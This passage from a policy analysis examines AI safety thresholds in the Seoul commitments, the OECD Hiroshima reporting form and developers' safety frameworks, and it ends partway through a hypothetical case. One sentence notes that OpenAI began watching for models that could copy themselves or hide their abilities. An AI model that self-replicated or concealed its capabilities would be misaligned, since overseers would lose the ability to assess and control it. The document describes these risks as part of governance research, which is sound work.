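The response discusses compute only in connection with binding rules. Its pages on voluntary measures instead cover company policies, government testing and the British AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration had likewise included a compute threshold in its executive order but not in its voluntary commitments. This supports the view that a voluntary text doesn't need a numerical threshold, which is also the explanation that best fits the Hiroshima code.

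Britain also did not want to rush into legislation. The response warns that binding measures introduced too early could miss the real risks, go out of date or stifle innovation. A numerical threshold in the Seoul text would have been voluntary, but journalists and other governments would probably have taken it as Britain's answer to a question it had just promised to discuss with experts.

### The "evolving state of the science"

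The commitments cite "the evolving state of the science in this area" as one reason for flexibility. The companies' approaches may change, and any company that changes its approach will publish an update with its reasons. This clause covers all eight paragraphs of the commitments, so it applies to thresholds too.

A company can revise its own framework whenever it likes, as long as it explains why, whereas the G7 governments can change the Hiroshima code only by agreeing again. Leaving thresholds to company documents therefore dealt with the problem of figures going out of date. This flexibility would have worked equally well for compute thresholds, so it better explains why the common text has no shared limit of any kind than why it neglects compute.

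The science was certainly moving. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which the UK government published in May 2024, estimated that better algorithms were making training 1.5 to 3 times more efficient every year. If some dangerous ability took 10^25 FLOP to produce at the time of the summit, then a year later it would take

Dividing 10^25 FLOP by 3 gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the faster rate, and dividing it by 1.5 gives about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the slower rate.

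A threshold fixed at 10^25 FLOP would already have begun to miss models with that ability. It would also have covered more and more models as compute grew, including some well behind the frontier.

The interim report was not much more encouraging about basing thresholds on capabilities. The field had no widely accepted definition of "capability", and users often discovered new abilities in a model after its release. The report came out too late to have shaped the drafting much, but governments had commissioned it at Bletchley, and it shows what experts were telling them.

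Risk was even harder to quantify. Under US aviation rules, which Koessler and colleagues give as a model, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators can work with such a number because they have long records of how aircraft fail. AI has no comparable record, and in some areas even the harm done without AI is uncertain. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) chose an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the harm that cybercrime does without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

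Governments would therefore have struggled in May 2024 to defend a shared figure on any measure. Asking each company to choose and explain its own thresholds was a reasonable start, and it let them try different methods.

### One text for companies from six countries

Nine of the sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), calls it particularly significant that both American and Chinese companies signed, given how differently their countries regulate technology.

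The drafters made this possible partly through the phrase "home governments", defined as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. When the text suggests that companies take a government's advice on thresholds or share unpublished details with one, it means the company's home government. Signing therefore did not require Zhipu.ai to accept guidance from Washington or OpenAI to accept it from Beijing. A shared compute threshold could not have varied by country in this way, and somebody would have had to choose it. The two obvious candidates were the American 10^26 and the European 10^25. With either one, companies from the other four countries would have been asked to adopt a foreign regulator's number.

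The companies also differed greatly in size. According to the interim report, the largest model with a publicly reported compute budget in 2023 was Inflection-2, at about 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore have covered no model whose developer had published its compute. A threshold of 10^25 would have roughly equalled the compute used for Inflection-2 and probably excluded several of the smaller signatories. Governments that wanted to announce a worldwide agreement had little reason to include a threshold that would have exempted some of the companies signing it.

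Outsiders could not have told with much confidence which side of a threshold the remaining companies were on. The interim report puts the error in estimates for undisclosed models such as GPT-4 at up to a factor of five. An estimate of 2 × 10^25 could therefore mean anything from 4 × 10^24, below the European threshold, to 10^26, the American threshold. A shared threshold would have required developers to disclose their training compute, but paragraph VII of the commitments, on transparency, allows them to withhold commercially sensitive information when the harm from publishing it would outweigh the benefit to society.

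We can only infer how much any of this influenced the drafters. No signatory is on record objecting to a numerical threshold during the negotiations, and the American companies, at least, were already subject to one in the United States.

### Should companies set their own limits?

The obvious objection to the Seoul approach is that the companies whose models create the risk also decide how much of it is acceptable. Critics raised similar objections at once. Freshfields noted complaints that the commitments were voluntary, and TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reported doubts that they were strict enough.

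Koessler and colleagues argue that a company with a finished model has strong incentives to decide that the risk is acceptable. Setting a threshold in advance makes this motivated reasoning harder, which supports the Seoul procedure. But the harm would fall mainly on people outside the company, who have no say in where the threshold goes. The three researchers therefore regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, while encouraging companies to experiment in the meantime. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) interprets the separate Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which governments planned thresholds of their own, as a sign that they were ready to challenge the industry's "self-imposed" limits.

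After two years of experience, another complaint is that the companies' thresholds are hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues find that companies have set thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and often rely on internal tests that outsiders can't check. They write that this could weaken standards across the industry, because a company with a looser threshold can release models faster while claiming to have met much the same commitments as its rivals, who then come under pressure to loosen theirs. They propose a common minimum with a shared method of measurement, which would leave any company free to be stricter.

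A compute figure would have partly addressed this complaint, because it is the same for every developer and fairly easy to audit, but Anterola and colleagues do not propose one. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm, which is the number of attempts in a year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success causes. For AI that automates AI research, they use the rate of progress. They conclude that the evidence in biology is still too thin for a number. People who want shared limits on what is tolerable tend to want them in units of harm, and limits of that kind were even less ready in 2024 than they are now.

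The drafters anticipated some of the criticism. Under paragraph II, companies should define their thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, and should publish an explanation of how they chose them. Under paragraph VIII, companies will also explain how outsiders, if any, help judge the risks and the framework itself.

Publication is the more valuable of these protections because it allowed Anterola and colleagues to compare the thresholds and find them inadequate. Government input is weaker than it sounds. Governments can comment on a threshold but have no power to refuse it, so a company could disregard their comments and still comply with the text. The phrase "as appropriate" also leaves open whether a company must ask for input at all.

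The British guide of October 2023 had been firmer on both points. It suggested thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It also suggested that companies inform governments when a model reached a threshold, and again before deployment. The Seoul text says only that it should be "possible to assess" a breach, and that companies share unpublished details with their governments "as appropriate". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Responsible Scaling*, which compared Anthropic's policy with the guide, had made verifiable risk thresholds its main recommendation. Whatever the reason for the softer wording, it left the commitments without some of the precision that a compute figure would also have supplied.

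Several people who praised the commitments in the official press release regarded them as unfinished. Yoshua Bengio, who led the interim report, said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Beth Barnes of METR called international agreement on red lines vital. Yi Zeng, who directs a Chinese centre for long-term AI, said that thresholds "need to be interoperable", meaning that one company's or country's thresholds should work with another's.

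### The clause on international agreements

Under Paragraph II, company thresholds should also "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". This condition is the most likely way for a shared number to enter the commitments. The drafters did not say which agreements they meant, but the bans on chemical and biological weapons are natural candidates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, traces the idea of intolerable risk in AI to treaties of that kind, which prohibit certain dangers outright instead of managing them.

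The clause has no cut-off date, so it can apply to agreements that governments make later. Suppose a group of states agreed that developers must run certain tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Signatories based in those states would then be expected to bring their frameworks into line, without any change to the Seoul text. The 27 states that joined the Ministerial Statement include the home states of fifteen of the original sixteen signatories, so an agreement among the same states would reach those fifteen companies. China did not join, so the agreement would not reach Zhipu.ai, the sixteenth, or any other Chinese signatory.

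The clause on international agreements does not bring in figures from domestic law. The American threshold came from an executive order and the European one from EU legislation, and neither is an agreement among the signatories' home governments as a whole. It is also unclear whether "agreement" covers political declarations or only treaties. The companies promised only that their thresholds "should" align with such agreements, which is weaker than the "will" that introduces the list of commitments.

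Compute is also a poor fit for the clause, which concerns thresholds for intolerable risk. A company could use a shared compute figure as a trigger for tests and still define its limits on release by capability, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. A strict reader might object that a trigger for tests is not a threshold in the sense of paragraph II. But in paragraph V the companies also promise to take account of "international standards" on how to identify and assess risk, and a standards body could include a compute figure in those standards without any government having to sign a treaty.

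## Why does the OECD reporting form not ask about training compute?

The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments set out what developers should do. Under the OECD reporting framework, organisations only report what they have done, so the OECD could have collected training compute figures without turning them into a rule. But none of the three versions of its questionnaire (the 2024 pilot, the February 2025 launch version and the May 2026 revision) asks for training compute.

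### The 2024 pilot

The G7 gave the OECD the narrow job of monitoring how organisations applied the Hiroshima code. The OECD drafted the questions with experts from companies, universities, research institutes and civil society. Its web page *G7 reporting framework* describes the OECD as "informed by leading AI developers", so the kind of companies that would fill in the form helped to shape it.

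The test form, the OECD's *Pilot phase* (2024), has 53 numbered questions, which follow the code's eleven actions in order, with the text of each action above its questions. None mentions compute or a numerical threshold. The closest questions, under Action 1, cover the metrics a developer uses to evaluate risk quantitatively, the limits of those evaluations, and the "checkpoints" in a system's life at which it carries them out. A developer that tested its models at every doubling of effective compute, as OpenAI had planned to do, could have reported that there. The form also invites links to safety frameworks and "responsible scaling policies", where a reader would find a company's thresholds.

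Twenty organisations in ten countries, including large technology companies, start-ups, universities and consultancies that audit AI systems, tried the form between July and September 2024. The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) summarises their complaints and does not mention compute. Fourteen wanted fewer repetitive questions, and twelve wanted clearer instructions, such as word limits and examples. Nine found key terms ambiguous, including "advanced AI systems" and "unreasonable risks". Six asked for a better fit with other voluntary schemes, such as the Seoul commitments, and four worried about disclosing confidential information. The G7 kept the individual responses private, so one of the twenty may have raised compute.

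The OECD could have responded to the complaint about "advanced AI systems", a term the code had left undefined, by introducing a compute threshold, at least for large general-purpose models. It chose a very broad definition instead. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of the first reports, the OECD counts any machine-based system as advanced if it infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. An ordinary spam filter would meet that definition, so almost any organisation that worked with AI could fill in the form.

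### The February 2025 version

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, launched on 7 February 2025, has 39 lettered questions in seven sections, arranged by theme instead of by action. Most of the answers are free text. Question 1(a) asks how an organisation defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks", but does not ask for its thresholds. Question 1(e) asks whether it uses quantitative or qualitative metrics to evaluate risk, and with what caveats. It also asks about channels for reporting incidents and rewards for people who disclose vulnerabilities, so an organisation can answer it fully with only one sentence on metrics.

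The OECD dropped the pilot's question about checkpoints while cutting repetition, as most of the pilot organisations had asked. It probably did not have compute in mind, but that question had given developers the best opportunity to mention compute.

President Trump's revocation of the US executive order, less than three weeks before the launch, cannot explain why the form has no compute question. The G7 had already agreed on the questionnaire by the end of 2024, according to a guide for Japanese organisations, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). The American threshold was still in force at that point, and so was the EU's AI Act.

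### What organisations reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, by the count in the Japanese ministry's *Reporting Framework*, and a twentieth in May. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an OECD working paper published that September, analysed those 20. Five more organisations reported between the paper's publication and the end of the year, so an OECD web page is mistaken in saying that the paper covered all 25.

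The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the paper, reports that organisations developing highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards. Organisations generally combined quantitative metrics with expert judgement. Larger technology companies paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Training compute is not among the ten main findings.

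Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shows how little a frontier developer could write. Anthropic answered "yes" to one of the eight questions in the first section, which covers identifying and evaluating risk, and answered the other seven by referring readers to the Transparency Hub on its website. Its answers on governance mention the Responsible Scaling Policy several times and note that all staff learn about it when they join. The report doesn't describe any of the policy's thresholds or give a compute figure for any model.

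This was a legitimate way to fill in the form, and it saved Anthropic from maintaining two accounts of the same policy. It was also fairly common. Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports and found that a third used links extensively. Some developers of foundation models wrote longer answers but still relied on their own published frameworks and were vague about how these worked in practice. The researchers noted that, paradoxically, the companies under the closest public scrutiny, which also had the most staff to write detailed answers, sometimes gave less detail than small firms with few documents to link to.

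### Version 2.0

In the May 2026 revision, the OECD replaced most of the open questions with a mix of tick-boxes and text. The *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, many with follow-ups. Symbols beside each question show whether it is for model developers, application developers or deployers.

The OECD said in its press release for the launch that it wanted to reach "beyond large model developers" and so encourage firms of all sizes to adopt AI (OECD, 2026). The first round had shown why the form needed changing. Small firms and service providers often couldn't answer questions about training data or safeguards because their suppliers or clients held the relevant information. Bogen and colleagues found that some specialised companies thought the whole exercise was meant for developers of foundation models, an impression that a question about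 frontier-scale compute would have reinforced.

The new version does ask about thresholds. Question 1 has a box for organisations that require safeguards beyond set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Question 1A asks how an organisation defines the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", may be considered "unreasonable". The first phrase comes from paragraph II of the Seoul commitments and the second from the Hiroshima code. A footnote says such thresholds could be based, for example, on capability, for which it cites the Seoul commitments, or on the severity of harm, including its scale and whether it can be reversed. It does not mention compute, although its wording would allow other kinds of threshold.

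Question 1A applies to all three roles, so a preparatory school answers the same question as OpenAI. An organisation with no formal thresholds may describe its policies or decision criteria instead. No question asks for a number. Question 29 comes closest to training compute, giving "computational efficiency" as an example of research on AI's environmental effects. The form asks for the size of the organisation, but the top category is 250 or more employees, which includes both OpenAI and the Paris transport operator RATP.

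The OECD's public list shows 31 reports on the new form dated 2 October 2026 and four from November. Mistral AI had pledged to report but was not on the list at the end of November. Nine of the 31 organisations are French, whereas none of the 25 in the first round were. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, so local promotion may have contributed as much to the growth as the simpler form did. Only a few of the 31, including Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the Seoul commitments.

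### Why is there no question about compute?

The simplest explanation is that the OECD's task was to monitor the code, and the code does not mention compute. The pilot form fits this explanation very well, since it turns the text of the code into questions, one action at a time. Action 3, for instance, lists what developers should publish about a new system: evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. The form turns that list into tick-boxes. If the list had included training compute, the form would almost certainly have had a box for it.

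Version 2.0, however, has a question on AI agents, which the code does not discuss. It also has one on publishing statistics about how people use AI, taken from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a more recent set of voluntary promises. By 2026 the OECD was therefore willing to add subjects that the G7 had not included in 2023, and it took some of them from other voluntary texts, as several pilot organisations had wanted. Two of the texts those organisations named, the Seoul commitments and the White House commitments of July 2023, have no compute figure either. The lack of a figure in one voluntary text thus made a figure in the next less likely.

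Confidentiality is another plausible reason, with some documentary support. The pilot form's introduction told organisations to leave out confidential information because details of model development "can be sensitive". The rules for version 2.0 forbid confidential information, and the OECD publishes every answer in full without screening it. Some leading developers don't disclose their training compute, so a compulsory question might have led them not to take part or to write that they could not answer.

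Secrecy explains why the form does not demand an exact compute figure, but not why it leaves out the subject altogether. The 2025 version asks about other sensitive subjects, including the sources of training data and how companies protect unreleased model weights. The OECD added "as appropriate" to the question about data sources, and it could have done the same for compute. It could also have asked for a range, such as whether an organisation had trained any model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A yes would have revealed little about a company already known to be at the frontier. The *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* also allows the OECD to request supporting information that it will not publish.

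The variety of respondents is also part of the reason. Most of the organisations on the 2026 list have never trained a model anywhere near 10^25 FLOP and would have had nothing useful to report. This explains the lack of a compute question better for the pilot and the first version, in which everyone got the same questions, than for version 2.0, in which role symbols let the OECD direct a question to only some respondents. The OECD recommends question 18, on the sources of training data, mainly to model developers, and it could have used the same symbol for a question on compute.

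A less discussed reason is that the form is about organisations, while training compute is a property of a model. Bogen and colleagues describe the framework as a bird's-eye view of how an institution behaves. Of the 24 reports they reviewed, 13 described practices across the whole company, 10 combined these with details of particular models, and only one focused on models. A company with dozens of models has no single figure for training compute. It could give the figure for its largest model, but readers would learn little from it about the policies and procedures that the rest of the form covers.

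The OECD would also have had little use for a training compute figure. Anyone in an eligible country may fill in the form, and no duty depends on what they write. The OECD checks that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but not whether the answers are true.

The link to the code is the most convincing explanation for why the first two versions did not ask about compute. For version 2.0, the OECD's wish to attract smaller organisations and the lack of any purpose for a compute figure probably mattered more. No OECD document gives a reason, and the subject may never have come up.

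The decision to broaden the form may later seem awkward if governments want to use the reports to address the dangers of frontier models. In October 2026 the G7's digital ministers discussed those dangers, including misuse and loss of control. According to a Japanese news report, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (Akinai, 2026), the chair's statement named the reporting framework among the existing work that governments could build on. Anyone using the reports to study frontier models must first pick out the frontier developers from a list that also includes consultancies and a school. The OECD's website lets visitors search by keyword, country and reporting period, but not by the scale of the models an organisation trains.

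### Can anyone compare the answers?

The G7 wanted reports that readers could compare, but the first-round reports were mostly not comparable. The 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues reviewed ran from 9 to 60 pages. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest mixed the two or did something else. Many reports did not distinguish safeguards already in use from planned ones. The reports described testing programmes but seldom gave error rates or benchmark scores that would show whether the programmes worked. The OECD also acknowledged that comparability was limited, and attributed this partly to the broad definition of advanced AI.

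The OECD found that some participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because they thought it would punish honesty and discourage others from taking part. The worry is reasonable in a voluntary scheme, since a company that admits to a weakness could rank below one that hides it. But companies with weak practices also benefit when nobody can compare them. Bogen and colleagues recommended adding quantitative measurements, though they did not specifically suggest training compute.

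The tick-boxes in version 2.0 are an improvement because a researcher can now count how many organisations claim to have capability thresholds without interpreting 35 written responses. But the boxes don't show where those thresholds are. Suppose one developer adds safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, while another waits until the model can help a trained biologist. Both would tick the same box. The difference might appear in their answers to question 1A, but that question is free text, and either company could answer with a link.

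A compute figure would have shown which respondents were training at the frontier, but it would not have distinguished between these two developers, who could have used the same amount of compute to train their models. To find out which is more cautious, a reader has to consult the companies' own published safety frameworks.

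## What thresholds did the companies set?

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that accepted the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework, and nine of those frameworks contained capability thresholds. For biological weapons, the leading developers describe much the same danger, but their wording differs enough that a model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. Three early frameworks also contained compute figures, given as multiples of earlier models' compute rather than as totals. Those three companies' current testing rules contain no compute figures.

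### Who published, and when

About four months after the Seoul summit, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with frameworks. METR counted twelve in March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline at the Paris summit, so at most twelve companies met it. The deadline seems to have prompted companies that were willing to publish, but the total was still twelve when METR counted again that December.

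Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories. The other two, Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic, joined later. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It leaves out two borderline cases. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

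METR's count includes the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, even though METR found that they lack capability thresholds, which are the kind most people associate with Seoul. Cohere's framework, for example, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Omitting capability thresholds is not necessarily a breach, because the Seoul text allowed companies to base thresholds on other things.

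The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, made a stricter count. In February 2025 it reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the commitments. METR, however, credits both companies with a framework.

### One danger, several thresholds

Nearly every framework covers biological weapons, so they are a good test of how far the companies agree. The table compares the main biological weapons threshold in Anthropic's policy of July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Amazon's framework. The OpenAI and Amazon entries are based on passages that METR quotes.

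| Developer | Whom the model would help | To do what | Compared with | Safeguards at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated | Filters on answers, access controls, bug bounties and security at least as strong as its current "ASL-3" protections |
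| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and security controls during development |
| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | "Security Level 2+", and a reasoned case for safety before outside release |
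| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | Reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Other public research and existing tools | "Appropriate safeguards" |

The four companies agree on the central idea that the danger becomes serious when a model lets people without rare expertise or large resources do things that now require them. The Seoul text did not specify this point, so their agreement is a modest success for the approach.

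The companies' thresholds differ first in how far the weapon-maker must get. OpenAI's requires only that the novice can create the threat. Anthropic's and Amazon's also mention deploying it, which is a separate and difficult task. Google DeepMind's refers to expected harm, so its staff must estimate how likely an attack is and how many people it would hurt.

The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021, so a new model can't look harmless just because rivals already offer similar help. Amazon compares its model with whatever else is public, but it is unclear from its wording whether that includes other companies' chatbots. If it does, every capable model a rival releases makes Amazon's threshold harder to reach.

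All four thresholds use words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "material" without specifying how much help is too much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in *AI Lab Watch*, a newsletter that follows the companies' safety practices, points out that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

Some companies have a second level, either above or below the first. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it when a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. OpenAI's "Critical" level is similar, and requires safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind instead added a lower level in 2026, for attacks that would do "significant but not severe" harm. A member of GovAI, an AI governance research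 organisation, objected in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) that the company does not explain how "significant" differs from "severe".

The same label can also mean different things at different companies. Microsoft and OpenAI both have a "High" level, but a model reaches Microsoft's if it gives an expert meaningful help with a novel threat. Under OpenAI's framework, that kind of help falls under the "Critical" level, and only if the novel threat is highly dangerous.

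xAI does give a number. In the version of its framework that METR quotes, the company will deploy a model if it answers fewer than one in twenty of the restricted biology and chemistry questions in an internal test. This is easier to check than any threshold in the table, but it measures something else. The four companies in the table ask what a model could help someone do before safeguards are applied, whereas xAI asks how often the model refuses. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens would pass xAI's test if it declined 96% of the questions.

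The safeguards are even harder to compare than the thresholds. Anthropic lists specific protections, OpenAI describes the result it wants, and Google DeepMind combines a review process with a security level based on a scale from RAND, a US research institute. A company's plans can also differ from its recommendations. For its higher biological threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to level 4 on RAND's scale, but it plans to extend its current ASL-3 protections to more uses of the model.

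### Compute multiples as a signal to test again

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set a multiple of effective compute at which to repeat their tests. OpenAI planned to repeat them at every doubling, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic's trigger was a fourfold increase. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. These multiples marked the point at which a company's last tests had become too old to rely on, not a level of danger.

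Effective compute rises with better algorithms as well as with more computation. In an example from a footnote in Anthropic's current policy, a developer uses three times as much compute in a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so its effective compute rises ninefold. At that rate, effective compute reaches *k* times its starting level after ln(*k*) / ln(9) years. OpenAI would have had to test again after about four months, Anthropic after seven and a half, and Google DeepMind after ten. If only raw compute counted, a fourfold trigger would have taken about fifteen months to reach.

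Suppose a company's last tested model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP already covers that model and would not trigger new tests as its successors grow. A fourfold trigger would require new tests at 8 × 10^25 in effective terms, again at 3.2 × 10^26, and so on. It would also require a company whose last model used only 10^23 FLOP to test again at 4 × 10^23, far below any threshold in law. A multiple therefore suits a company's own testing schedule but can't be used to decide which developers to regulate, because it applies to large and small ones alike.

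Another weakness of effective compute is that each company measures its own efficiency. Suppose two developers both double their training compute and adopt the same new method. If one estimates that the method doubled efficiency, its effective compute has risen fourfold, enough to require a test under Anthropic's threshold. If the other estimates an improvement of 1.5 times, its effective compute has risen only threefold and no test is due. An outsider would struggle to tell which estimate was right.

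Anthropic found such rules hard to follow. Its first policy also required a "buffer", a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute between the current model and the danger point. New tests were due at every fourfold increase, so the company would test again before using up the margin. In an October 2024 review, posted on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline.

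The company then replaced the numerical buffer with a requirement for informal estimates. It kept the fourfold compute trigger and extended the deadline for testing improvements made after pre-training from three months to six. It set that deadline in calendar time because it had no good way to measure those improvements. At the ninefold annual pace in the example above, the six-month limit would have come before the compute trigger.

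None of the three companies' current testing rules uses a compute multiple. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model before its first outside release, and tests later versions if they are capable enough to undermine the earlier judgement of risk. Model size is only one factor it considers. Anthropic kept its fourfold trigger through version 2.2 of its policy, but version 3.4 has no such trigger. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed.

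Naver was an exception in December 2025. It aimed to test every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold, and said the amount of compute could indicate capability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR also quotes, lists training compute as a possible trigger for lighter tests.

Outsiders could not have checked the multiples, so they lost little when the companies dropped them. The companies' own safety staff may have lost more, because a manager in a hurry can more easily dispute that a new model is "significantly more capable" than that an agreed measure has increased fourfold.

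METR quotes nine companies on when they test, but none of the passages gives an absolute compute total in FLOP, and neither does Anthropic's July 2026 policy. Magic used a fixed number to decide when to begin its full set of tests, but the number was a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. This score served as an initial filter, as a compute threshold can.

### What the revisions changed

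The leading companies have revised their frameworks often. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four. Some changes tightened the thresholds or safeguards and others loosened them, sometimes in the same document.

According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI stopped evaluating persuasion as a separate risk when it revised its system in April 2025, although its recent models had already reached "medium" in that category. It also dropped the distinction between low and medium risk, but began to watch for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities.

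The biological thresholds also changed. In OpenAI's 2023 version, a model reached "High" if it enabled an expert to develop any novel threat, even a weak one. The company had explained that a weak novel threat would be an early sign of catastrophic ones. The 2025 version removed this condition from "High", which also removed the early warning. But it introduced the fixed 2021 baseline, which makes the remaining condition more demanding as public tools improve.

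Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision mostly made its policy stricter. Besides adding the lower threshold, it raised the recommended security for dangerous models from RAND's level 2 to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. The GovAI reviewer welcomed both changes but found the new governance section thin because it leaves out who can block a release.

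The most consequential revision was Anthropic's, in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

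If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research, it still promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It makes a similar promise if all its relevant competitors can already make such an argument. If several companies are close together and some are careless, it promises only to consider a pause. That is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold, with no exception for competition.

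GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gave the rewrite a mixed review. GovAI valued the new risk reports and thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company would not keep in practice. But it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Other frameworks already took competitors into account. Google DeepMind may consider similar models that are already public when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported in 2025 that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This reasoning is sound for one release, because a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. But if every company applies it, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all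 of them without anyone changing a threshold.

### How outsiders graded the frameworks

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

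These scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, so they also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting existing practices.

Thresholds were among the weakest parts of the companies' frameworks. Even a framework combining every company's best practices would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the category that includes setting limits on risk, compared with 75% on governance. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The researchers also found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification.

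SaferAI graded only the written frameworks, so a company that behaves better than its framework requires gets no credit. The study appeared before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, so the 34% does not describe the current version.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, assesses companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey that five completed. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic again came first, with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Two Seoul signatories, xAI and Mistral AI, failed, as did China's DeepSeek, which did not sign.

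The reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier promises to pause near a danger threshold. Several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger AI safety measures, so their overall grades may be harsher than those of other experts. Their finding about Anthropic, at least, matches the text of the company's policy. Mistral replied that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights, since the businesses that use those models can add their own controls.

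### Would two companies treat the same model alike?

Suppose tests show that a new model can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen, but not through spreading it. With its safeguards on, the model answers 3% of the restricted questions in xAI's test. A rival has already released a similar model with weaker safeguards.

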